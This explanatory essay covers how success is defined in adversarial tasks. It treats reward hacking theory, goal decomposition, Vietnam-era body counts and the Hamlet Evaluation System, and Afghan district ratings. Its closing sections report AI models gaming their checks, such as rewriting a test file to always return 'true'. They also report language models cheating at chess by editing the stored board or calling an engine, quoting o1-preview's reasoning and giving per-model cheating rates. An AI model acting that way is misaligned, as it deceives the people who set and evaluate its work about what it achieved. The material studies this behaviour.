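# Defining success for AI in adversarial tasks, and splitting goals into answerable questions

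## Why success is hard to define when there is an opponent and more than one aim

An adversarial task is one whose outcome depends on an opponent who adapts to what one does. Examples include defending a computer network, negotiating a contract and fighting a war. People have long had to judge how well they were doing at such tasks. The problem is sharper in artificial intelligence (AI) because engineers who train or test an AI system have to write down its success criterion, the rule that decides whether, or how far, the system accomplished the task.

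Success is hard to define in network defence. The defender wants the data intact, the service running and the intruder gone, but these aims conflict. Unplugging every machine, for example, protects the data but ends the service. Success is also hard to observe directly. A quiet month may mean that the defence held, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder got in and nobody has noticed yet. The attacker also adapts to what the defender does, so a measure that tracked success last year may no longer do so.

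### Proxies, rewards and specification gaming

People usually deal with this difficulty by measuring a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure than the goal and stands in for it, such as the number of security alerts closed per week. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, argue that typical machine-learning methods force designers to do this, because they must write the objective in mathematics and what they write is a simplified version of what they want. They distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). For example, a designer who wants a robot to move a mug without breaking anything might write down a penalty for slowness and a required distance from other objects, then discover from the robot's behaviour what those two terms left out.

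Specification gaming means meeting the literal criterion without achieving what its author intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking it on the blue block.

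Most of the exact work on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Under a deterministic policy, the agent always takes the same action in the same situation, while under a stochastic policy it chooses among actions with certain probabilities. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its expected return. When the criterion is a training reward, specification gaming is called reward hacking.

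Rewards can be sparse or dense. A sparse reward is given only when the agent reaches a goal state, such as the finish line of a race. A dense reward adds or subtracts small amounts for events along the way. Sparse rewards match the goal more closely, but an agent that starts by acting more or less at random may never reach the finish line and so never learn anything. Dense rewards are often necessary for an agent to find a distant objective within a practical amount of training, according to *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026). However, they can go wrong in more ways. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, designers gave an agent extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and the boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

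There is a known way of adding intermediate payments safely. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed that the best policy stays the same if every extra payment has the form

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

where s is the state the agent leaves, a its action, s′ the state it enters, γ the factor that discounts later rewards, and φ any function that assigns each state a number (its "potential"). The reason is that the payments cancel. What the agent gains by entering a state it gives back on leaving, and over an unending run only the potential of the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy. A boat that circles earns nothing extra. But the result protects only against errors in the added payments. It presupposes a correct reward to add them to, and a network defender has none.

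Rewarding only the final outcome doesn't remove the difficulty either, because it is easy to forget a condition when describing that outcome. The height of the red block described the final outcome incompletely. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller description would also have required the block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

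These problems also occur outside old video games. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a test environment in which a language model must solve an arithmetic puzzle by writing code. The proxy reward is 1 if a test file returns "true". The true reward, hidden from the model during training, depends on whether the answer solves the original puzzle. A model can rewrite the test file to always return "true" without solving the original puzzle, which gives it a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved. It concludes that large models trained on internet-scale data have not resolved the problem and can make it worse.

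### How safe a proxy can be

Anecdotes leave open whether a careful designer could find a proxy that is safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. Let J₁ be the value of a policy under the true reward and J₂ its value under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

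$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains a pair, π′ and π, such that switching from π′ to π raises the expected proxy return but lowers the expected true return. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and switching policies within the set to raise the expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return.

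Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than another choice. If the designer rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true reward 1) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, true reward 2), so this pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. A proxy that rounds the rooms' values can also be safe or hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (2 against 1) above the kitchen alone, though they are worth only 2.5 to the owner.

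Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a trivial reward, such as a constant one, gives every policy the same value. A proxy that is simpler than the true reward and still ranks some policies above others is therefore always hackable.

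The proof rests on the fact that value is linear in how often a policy does each thing:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F^π(s,a) is the discounted number of times that the policy does so. These counts are the coordinates of a point that represents the policy. Policies with equal true value lie on parallel planes, and policies with equal proxy value lie on another set of parallel planes. If the two sets differ in tilt, then from any point with some room around it, there is a step that raises the proxy value and lowers the true value. Such a point always exists because stochastic policies fill a solid region. The same problem arises if we consider only policies whose value is within a small distance of the best, because they also fill a solid region.

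Any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently has some safe and informative proxy, though it may not be the one the designer has thought of. Because there are gaps between the policies, a proxy can be adjusted until two policies with different true values have the same proxy value, without reversing the order of any two policies. The cleaning robot that either cleans a room or doesn't has only eight policies, which is why rewarding the attic and the bedroom was safe. That proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.6, has a proxy value and a true value of 0.6. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and the kitchen always has a lower proxy value, 0.5, but a higher true value, 1.5.

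The definition is very strict, as the paper acknowledges, and hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" in practice. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if the only reversal involves behaviour that training would never reach. For example, a robot that learns to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change, though such a policy would have a low proxy score and a high true one. The paper also reports experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

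Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a definition which only a rescaled copy of the true reward can satisfy is too restrictive, and that a useful one needs a threshold below which the true reward counts as bad. Their own version, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, starts from a reference policy π_ref, under which proxy and true reward correlate. The proxy is hackable if

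$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

that is, if the best policy by the proxy does worse on the true reward than the policy one started from. This is closer to what an engineer cares about. It is also harder to apply to a war or a network, where nobody can compute the true value of either policy. What survives of the stricter result is a warning about where safety can come from. If the proxy cannot supply it, the designer has to limit the available policies or limit how hard the system optimises.

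### What an opponent adds

Both definitions apply to a single environment, with fixed rules for how the world responds to each action. An opponent can count as part of those rules only while its habits stay the same. If they change, so does the environment, and a proxy that was unhackable against last year's attackers may be hackable against this year's.

If success is defined as winning games, an AI system can also do very well by exploiting its opponent. Rudner and Toner mention a tic-tac-toe program that evolved to win by making moves that crashed its opponent's software.

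The designer must decide, too, which opponent the score refers to. Write J(π, o) for the value of policy π against opponent o. Success against the average opponent is

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\,[\,J(\pi,o)\,]$$

where D is the distribution of opponents that one expects to meet. Success against the worst opponent is

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{o\in O} J(\pi,o)$$

where O is the set of opponents that one considers possible. Suppose that nine attackers in ten use well-known tools and the tenth writes new ones. One defence scores 1 against the nine and 0.1 against the tenth, an average of 0.91 and a worst case of 0.1. Another scores 0.8 against everybody. The average favours the first defence and the worst case favours the second.

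The average would often be the sensible choice if D were fixed, but attackers can change it. Once they learn that new tools get through, more of them will write new tools, and when half of them do, the average of the first defence falls to 0.55 while the second still scores 0.8. The software engineer Axel van Lamsweerde gives another example in *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (2004). An ordinary risk analysis of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground might overlook the case of several planes crashing into adjacent buildings at almost the same time, or rate it as extremely unlikely. It is extremely unlikely as a coincidence, but the estimate changes completely once the analysis includes terrorists and their aims.

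A worst-case score depends on which opponents O includes. If O includes an attacker who already holds every password, all defences score near zero and the criterion can't be used to compare them. Leaving out an attacker who exists can make a defence look safer than it is. Testers also can't try every member of a large O, so they find only the lowest score so far, and the true minimum may be well below it.

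### Splitting the goal

People often deal with this difficulty by decomposition, which means replacing one question or goal with several smaller ones and then combining the answers. For example, "Did the defence succeed?" becomes "Are the data intact?", "Did the service keep running?" and "Is the intruder gone?". An evaluator can check each of these, but together they are still a proxy for the original goal. Testing the proxy means checking whether the questions cover the goal, whether the answers are trustworthy, and whether the rule that combines them preserves the goal.

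Coverage asks whether a yes to every sub-question guarantees that the goal was met. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should do before anyone builds it, has an exact condition for this. Van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, calls a set of sub-goals SG₁ to SGₙ complete for a goal G if

$$\{SG_1, \dots, SG_n, Dom\} \models G$$

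where Dom is the set of known facts about the domain and the sign ⊨ means "entails": in every situation in which everything on the left is true, G is true as well. He adds two further conditions. The sub-goals must not contradict each other or the known facts, and none of them may be superfluous.

His running example is an ambulance service whose goal is to have an ambulance on the scene within 14 minutes of a reported incident. The sub-goals are that the service allocates an ambulance to every reported incident, that every allocated ambulance sets out, and that every ambulance that sets out arrives in time. A program can check a list like this by searching for a situation in which all the sub-goals and domain facts hold but the goal still fails. Any such situation points to a missing sub-goal. If the program finds none, the list is complete only relative to the domain facts it was given.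 Real ambulances get stuck in traffic, break down, or get lost because the crew doesn't know the area and the GPS has failed, and an analyst has to think of these obstacles before a program can reason about them.

Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001) separates goals that a system either meets or doesn't from soft goals, which it can meet only to a degree. A working service is usually a soft goal. The sub-goals of a soft goal at best contribute to it within acceptable limits, and two of them may conflict.

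In *From System Goals to Intruder Anti-Goals* (2003), van Lamsweerde, Brohez and colleagues present a method for finding missing sub-goals in tasks with an opponent by listing what an attacker would want. They negate each security goal to get an "anti-goal", then ask who would benefit from it, why that person would want it, and how that person could bring it about. They keep asking until they reach either something the attacker can do or a weakness in the software. Each endpoint suggests a new requirement.

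They try this on an online bank that wants no outsider to know both an account's number and its PIN. An attacker who has an account number might try one PIN after another, so banks allow, say, three attempts. But an attacker might also pick one PIN and try it on many account numbers, which a limit on attempts per account does not stop. This second attack had already happened. A list of sub-questions written only from the bank's side could easily have ended with "Does the system limit PIN attempts?"

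Even a complete list of sub-questions is no use if the judge, the human or model that answers them, gets the answers wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained on human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it looked like it was grasping it. The question was fine, but the judge couldn't see enough to answer it correctly. In an adversarial task, the opponent may also hide evidence from the judge. If an intruder deletes the logs, the judge is very likely to answer "yes" to "Is the intruder gone?" even when the intruder is still there.

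The remaining decision is which combination rule to use to turn the sub-answers into one verdict. Common choices are a weighted sum and a requirement that every item reach a minimum.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a judge accurately scores a network defender from 0 to 1 on each of three aims, which are keeping data intact, keeping the service working and removing the intruder. The defender could follow Policy A, which fights the intruder while keeping most of the service up, or Policy B, which switches the network off.

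| Policy | Intact data | Working service | Intruder removed | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | At least 0.75 on every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.89 | Passes |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Fails |

Under the second set of weights, the best defence is to have no network, even though the weights look reasonable. A bank might well care about its data six times as much as about a few hours of service. B wins whenever the weight on service is below one ninth, however the designer divides the rest. If the first set of weights matches what the owner wants, the second is a hackable proxy in the sense defined above, because it reverses the order of A and B. Reward functions for real network defence contain weights of this kind, and so do the lists of criteria on which developers train language models.

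A designer who is unsure of the weights can try several. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes a similar approach for training, optimising against a set of plausible proxies at once. In the example, A's lower total under the two sets of weights is 0.86 and B's is 0.60, so A is the safer choice. Requiring at least 0.75 on every item also rejects B and needs no weights, but it discards some information, because a defence that scored exactly 0.75 on all three items would pass just as A does. Someone also has to justify the 0.75 threshold.

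Policy C traces the attack to a hospital's computers, which the intruder had taken over and was using as a relay, and knocks them offline. It scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the same as A, and passes the threshold. No choice of weights can put it below A, because no item covers harm to bystanders.

The same paper repeats a distinction by Pan and colleagues between misweighting and errors of scope, in which the proxy measures only part of what matters. Policy B benefits from a misweighting and policy C from an error of scope. Trying other weights or a stricter threshold helps only with misweighting. The entailment condition would reveal the error of scope if the designer had written "without harming third parties" into the goal G, since C would satisfy every sub-goal but fail G. But a designer who forgot the hospital when drawing up the list has probably left it out of G too, and then the formal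 check passes.

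## Measuring progress in the Vietnam War: body counts and the Hamlet Evaluation System

In 1965 the United States sent about 200,000 troops to South Vietnam to stop a communist insurgency, the Viet Cong, from taking over the country. North Vietnam supported the insurgents and sent its own soldiers. Tufts University's *Vietnam* describes a war with few regular battles and no fixed front lines, fought through hundreds of small actions to control villages and their people. The South Vietnamese government already held the contested land in name, so commanders couldn't judge their progress from a map. The US command instead measured success by counting enemy dead and, from January 1967, by also grading South Vietnam's hamlets, the small settlements that make up a village.

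### The body count

The theory behind the body count was attrition. If US and South Vietnamese forces killed enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, the enemy would eventually be unable to fight. Write N for the enemy's strength at the start of month t, L for its losses during the month and R for its replacements:

$$N_{t+1} = N_t - L_t + R_t$$

The enemy grows weaker only if L is larger than R. A perfectly accurate body count would give most of L but none of R. North Vietnam could send more men, the Viet Cong could recruit more villagers, and both could reduce their losses by avoiding battle for a while. In the mid-1960s the CIA and military intelligence also disagreed about N, the number of enemy fighters, partly because it was unclear how to count part-time village militias.

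Some ways of killing the enemy also increased R. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, estimate that bombing populated areas led more Vietnamese to take part in the Viet Cong's military and political activities. A commander who looked only at the body count would have missed this increase.

The counts were also inaccurate. Superiors judged units by counts that the units reported themselves, and often nobody else could check them. Dell and Querubin describe the surviving figures on Viet Cong casualties as exaggerated and based on thin information. A unit could raise its count by guessing high or by reporting dead civilians as enemy fighters. In Operation Speedy Express, a campaign in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the US Army's 9th Infantry Division reported killing nearly 11,000 enemy fighters but capturing fewer than 750 weapons. That gap is hard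 to explain if nearly all of the dead were armed fighters, though it doesn't show how many were civilians, because guerrillas may have hidden some weapons or carried them away.

Inflated body counts misled headquarters about the war, but judging units by the count could also change how soldiers fought. A unit under pressure to produce a high count had a reason to shoot when it was unsure whether someone was a civilian. This is specification gaming by people, and it did more damage than inflating the reports.

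### Eighteen letters for each hamlet

Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, had run the Ford Motor Company and wanted to manage the war with data. Since 1964 the US and South Vietnam had reported jointly on the countryside, emphasizing military security most. McNamara asked for a better system, and his analysts produced the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES). *Hamlet Evaluation System Files* (2023), the documentation that the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) keeps with the data, explains how the system worked.

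Each month, the American adviser in each district filled in a worksheet for every hamlet there that was at least partly under government control. The file for 1967 contains more than 12,000 records a month. The adviser gave the hamlet a letter from A (best) to E (worst) on each of 18 indicators:

| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Viet Cong military activity | Village guerrilla unit; outside forces; military incidents |
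| Viet Cong political activity | Secret organisation in the hamlet; the same in the village; subversive acts |
| Friendly security | Hamlet defence plan; help from outside forces; internal security |
| Government administration | Management; response to what people wanted; public information |
| Health, education and welfare | Medical services; schooling; welfare |
| Economic development | Self-help projects; public works; economic programmes |

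The first nine indicators measured security and the other nine measured development. The adviser also gave each group a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The US command in Vietnam published a description of a typical hamlet at each grade. In an A hamlet, for example, the Viet Cong's secret organisation appeared to be gone and no incidents occurred. In an E hamlet the Viet Cong carried out attacks and ambushes and collected taxes, and government officials usually came only in the daytime.

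To get the overall grade, the system turned each letter into points, from 5 for an A to 1 for an E, and took the average. An average of at least 4.5 was an A, at least 3.5 a B, at least 2.5 a C and at least 1.5 a D. Anything lower was an E. Advisers didn't score hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled, which received the separate label "VC".

The command's own instructions include an example. A hamlet gets three As, four Bs and two Cs for security, but two Cs, four Ds and three Es for development. Its average is

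$$\frac{(3\cdot 5 + 4\cdot 4 + 2\cdot 3) + (2\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 1)}{18} = \frac{37 + 17}{18} = 3.0$$

and so it is a C. On security alone the hamlet would have been a B, and on development alone a D.

A second hamlet with these letters reversed, with good schools and clinics but poor security, would also average 3.0 and get a C. Even a hamlet with an E on every security indicator and an A on every development indicator would get a C, and the command classed A, B and C hamlets together as "relatively secure". Probably no hamlet was that lopsided, but under this formula good schools could offset ambushes in a hamlet's grade.

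There was an argument for including development, since NARA suggests that the new grades may have tracked permanent progress better than the earlier reports, which mostly tracked military protection. The monthly reports also graded security and development separately, so a reader could have distinguished the two C hamlets by those grades, but not by the overall grade alone.

The letter ratings were also unreliable. A research contractor compared the advisers' ratings from April 1967 with the views of hamlet chiefs, residents and its own field team, and found that the advisers weren't all applying the same standard, so a hamlet rated B in one district might have been rated C in the next.

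### Replacing opinions with facts

Under the 1970 revision of HES, advisers reported facts and a computer assigned the grades. Previously, advisers had to decide whether, for example, Viet Cong military activity deserved a C or a D. According to Dell and Querubin, the revised system had 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly, about security, politics and the economy. One question was whether armed enemy forces had been present in inhabited parts of the hamlet that month, and the possible answers were no, once, sporadically and regularly.

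One of the more ingenious questions asked whether people the Viet Cong were likely to target, such as local officials, slept in their own homes at night. An official who judged wrongly could be killed, so where he slept was evidence of how safe he really thought the hamlet was. The new questions also covered harms that the original 18 indicators didn't explicitly measure, such as friendly forces killing civilians or damaging their property.

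Most of the questions fed into 19 "submodels", each on a topic such as enemy military presence, law enforcement or public health. For each submodel the computer started by assuming that the hamlet was equally likely to belong to any of five classes, A to E. It then updated these probabilities using Bayes' rule, which makes a class more probable if the answers given are the ones that hamlets of that class would be likely to produce. With k as the class, counted from 5 for A to 1 for E, and r₁ to rₙ as the answers, the calculation is

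$$P(k \mid r_1,\dots,r_n) = \frac{\prod_i P(r_i \mid k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}\prod_i P(r_i \mid j)}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,P(k \mid r_1,\dots,r_n)$$

Suppose a submodel has only two questions. The adviser answers that armed enemy forces were present sporadically, and that a few households live where enemy recruiters and tax collectors move freely at night.

| Class | Points | Chance of first answer | Chance of second answer | Product | Probability after both |
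|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| B | 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.093 |
| C | 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.497 |
| D | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.311 |
| E | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.093 |

The score is 2.61, which the computer rounded to 3, a C. It then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until one grade was left. When it combined two, it took their average and rounded down, so this C and a B from another submodel would give a C.

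This method applied the same standard everywhere, but its quality depended on probabilities taken from a survey of military officers. In the records Dell and Querubin found for one submodel, the officers' estimates varied widely and often didn't add up to one. John Penquite, who designed the system, concluded that "there are no experts" on the war. His team threw out the most extreme answers and averaged the rest.

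The probabilities were classified, and the people who collected the data didn't know them. An adviser could guess that reporting an attack would lower a hamlet's grade, but he couldn't work out which answer would move it from a C to a B. If people had adjusted answers to push hamlets just over a threshold, unusually many hamlets would have scored right above it. Dell and Querubin looked for such clusters and found none. This is good evidence against that kind of adjustment, but advisers could still have been too optimistic in general.

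### Could the advisers know the answers?

Advisers could find definite answers to many of the new questions, such as whether the hamlet had a market or an elected chief. Others were about things the Viet Cong were trying to hide. The best possible answer about the enemy's secret organisation was that there was none "known or suspected", and a hamlet would get that answer whether it had no such organisation or a well-hidden one.

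Another question was what share of the village's secret Viet Cong members that friendly intelligence had identified, with options such as "less than 10%" and "all or nearly all". The question was precise, but answering it required knowing how many members there were in total, and the Viet Cong held that information. If intelligence officers had ten names, those might be all the members or only a tenth of them.

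The form did record some of the reasons for doubt. Advisers had to state whether an American had visited the hamlet that month and for how long, and whether their information came from the hamlet itself or only from village or district officials. They also noted whether the South Vietnamese district chief agreed with their answers. An analyst could use these answers to separate first-hand reports from hearsay, but the overall letter grade didn't show the difference.

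David Donovan, who served in Vietnam, wrote in a 1985 memoir that overworked advisers delegated the questionnaire or rushed through it, and inflated their answers over time to suggest progress. Dell and Querubin accept that haste and delegation were probably common, but they doubt that this inflation was widespread, because grades tended to fall between 1969 and 1973. That is a fair reply to the claim that the system always showed progress, but falling grades can still be too high if conditions worsen faster than the grades fall.

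### What the grades left out

Even if every answer had been accurate, the grades would not have shown whether the US was winning. In the terms of the coverage test, every sub-goal could hold while the goal failed. A central American aim was a South Vietnamese state that could resist communism after US forces left, but HES measured conditions in the hamlets while those forces were there or US support continued. A hamlet could be free of guerrillas and have a working school in a country whose army would lose to a conventional invasion. By 1970 US officials believed that 93% of the rural population lived in "relatively secure" places. The US withdrew in 1973, and North Vietnam took Saigon in April 1975.

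Its designers built HES to measure the security of the population and never claimed that a good grade in every hamlet would guarantee victory. The problem arose when officials used the total to judge whether they were winning the war.

A hamlet's grade also depended on how the scoring weighted different factors. In January 1971 the Defense Department gave more weight to political factors, such as terrorism and the Viet Cong's secret organisation, and less to the economy, so a grade could change that month even if conditions in the hamlet stayed the same.

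The Vietnam Special Studies Group, a task force, used about ten answers from the same data. Rather than averaging them, it sorted hamlets into categories such as government control, Viet Cong control and influence by both sides. According to NARA, it also had a category for hamlets it couldn't rate and several "veto" categories, in which signs of the Viet Cong blocked a finding of government control. Under a veto rule, having a clinic can't offset the presence of an enemy tax collector. The rule is also more sensitive to errors than an average, because one wrong answer can change a hamlet's category.

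Rounding could affect whether a hamlet was bombed, because planners used the overall grade as one factor in choosing targets. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above it, which had been similar before they were graded. In the quarter after grading, the share of months in which bombs or shells hit nearby was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below the threshold, against an average of 28%. During a trial in 1969, when the computer calculated grades but nobody distributed them, falling below a threshold had no such effect, which is strong evidence that the grade itself caused the difference.

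The bombing then made the grades worse. Among hamlets where the threshold determined whether they were bombed, going from no strikes to the average level raised the chance of a local Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points and made the village committee's posts 21 points less likely to be filled. A hamlet with a slightly lower grade was more likely to be bombed, and the bombing made it less secure, which lowered its next grade and made further bombing more likely.

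### Was the data useful?

Critics of HES mostly object to how the command used it. The historian Gregory Daddis, in *No Sure Victory* (2011), thinks that the people who collected the data tried hard enough. According to Dell and Querubin's summary of his work, the main failure was that the command relied on summary statistics without carefully working out what they implied about its policies. Connable's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), a RAND Corporation study of Vietnam and Afghanistan, argues that wars against insurgents are too unpredictable for centralised, quantitative assessment. It proposes "contextual assessment", in which commanders at each level explain the data from their own area and send that explanation up the chain of command with the numbers.

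Researchers who use HES to compare places have been more positive. Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, found that the killing of civilians depended on how much control each side had over an area, as existing theories of civil war predicted. This pattern would be hard to explain if the answers had been mostly noise. However, HES included questions about assassinations and other terrorism, so its overall grades partly measure violence. A comparison between control and killing is convincing only if the measure of control leaves those answers out. Dell and Querubin provide some independent support, since they found patterns similar to those in HES when they measured the effects of bombing with military records and public opinion surveys.

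The critics and the defenders can both be right. An adviser who overstated security by the same amount in every hamlet would inflate the national total but still rank his hamlets correctly. The data can be useful for showing where the Viet Cong were stronger, even if the percentage of "relatively secure" people was a poor guide to how the war was going.

### Performance, effectiveness and Afghanistan

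US military doctrine later separated measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. Measures of performance track whether forces carried out their tasks, for example how many patrols they ran or how many wells they dug. Measures of effectiveness track whether conditions moved toward the objective, for example whether people can travel safely to market. The revised HES included both kinds without labelling them, such as whether a village had rehearsed its defence plan (performance) and whether officials slept at home (effectiveness).

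The distinction guards against counting effort as success. War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet* lists figures the US military has come to collect, including munitions expended, dollars spent on development, the share of a country with electricity, and poll results. The first two can rise for years while the war goes badly. Electricity and polls are closer to what commanders want to change, but they are still proxies. For example, a town may have electricity because the insurgents allow it.

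The NATO-led mission in Afghanistan rated the country's 407 districts on a five-step scale from insurgent control to government control, intending the ratings as a measure of effectiveness. The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, an independent auditor, published the results in quarterly reports to Congress. The share of districts under government control or influence fell from 72% in November 2015 to about 54% in October 2018.

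The inspector general then reported in April 2019 that the mission had stopped producing the ratings. The mission said they were of limited use for the commander's decisions. That may have been true, since the ratings depended on judgement and a district can be large and divided. But the figures had been getting worse, and the public lost one of its few regular measures of how the war was going. The Afghan government collapsed in August 2021.

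## Contests with a countable winner: chess, Go, sales and elections

In Vietnam nobody could observe progress towards victory directly, so officials relied on proxies. Other contests have a result that anyone can count. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, an election ends with a number of votes for each candidate, and a shop has a record of its sales. Success seems easiest to define for adversarial tasks like these, although the count doesn't show how the winner won or whether they would have beaten a different opponent.

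### Chess

In February 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, by Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. The researchers told several language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. According to *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025), the models played black and entered their moves through a command line, which also gave them access to the files that ran the game.

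Some models used that access to cheat, either by having Stockfish choose their moves or by altering the stored game. The researchers ran hundreds of games with each model. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%, according to *Entries Tagged "chess"*, a page of the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog. These figures include failed attempts. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried something similar only after a hint that normal play would fail.

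The researchers could also read the models' written reasoning. In one game it was losing, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the file that stored the positions of the pieces, and its opponent resigned.

One objection is that nobody had told the models not to cheat. The researchers gave them a goal they couldn't reach by honest play and the means to reach it dishonestly. As *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* describes it, the experiment shows what models do when honesty conflicts with the goal. It may not reveal much about how they behave in ordinary work. A related objection is that most people would cheat too if they had the chance. Klein, in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, quotes the researchers' answer: "We would like AIs to be trustworthy, to help humans, and not cheat them."

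That answer explains why cheating would be bad, but not why this was cheating. A user who sets an impossible opponent and gives the model a command line might want a clever workaround, since many computer-security puzzles are set up that way. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a better reply in *CheatBench*, arguing that people usually leave the expectation of honest work unstated. An interviewer doesn't list every forbidden act, and a user couldn't. Listing them would also change what the test measures, because it would hint to the model that somebody is checking.

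One board-game test removes much of the ambiguity. An AI agent plays chess or Go against another model from a favourable position, so it has a realistic chance of winning honestly. A configuration file gives the location of a game engine. Coming across the file is fine, but calling the engine counts as cheating, even if the call fails.

| Model | Games in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 100% |
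| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% |

Several models from 2026 cheat at games even when cheating isn't the only way to win. A rate of zero at games doesn't show that a model won't cheat at other tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at games but did so every time in five of the benchmark's other categories, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematics tasks. The rates also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's own software with a general-purpose version, GPT-6 Astra's rate at games rose from 25% to 57.5%.

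The wording of the prompt also affects how much agents cheat. Dean Valentine published another chess test in September 2026, in which the prompt asked agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". Phan and colleagues repeated it with one sentence changed, so that the agents had to show their chess ability against other players, and cheating fell sharply. This supports part of the objection, because calling an algorithm for help is a fairly natural reading of a request to beat the best algorithms. But wording doesn't explain all the cheating. Adding "Don't cheat!" to tasks across the benchmark could reduce cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work.

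Whether one blames the models or the instructions, "win the game" was a bad success criterion, because an altered board satisfied it. A referee program on a separate machine could easily fix part of this by keeping the official position and accepting only legal moves, so that editing a file would achieve nothing. The referee still couldn't detect who had chosen the moves, because a move suggested by Stockfish is also legal. Human tournaments ban phones for this reason.

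### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and now plays far better than any human. Before each move it searches possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines.

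In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own side of each game. It could check what KataGo's neural network would do in any position, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers.

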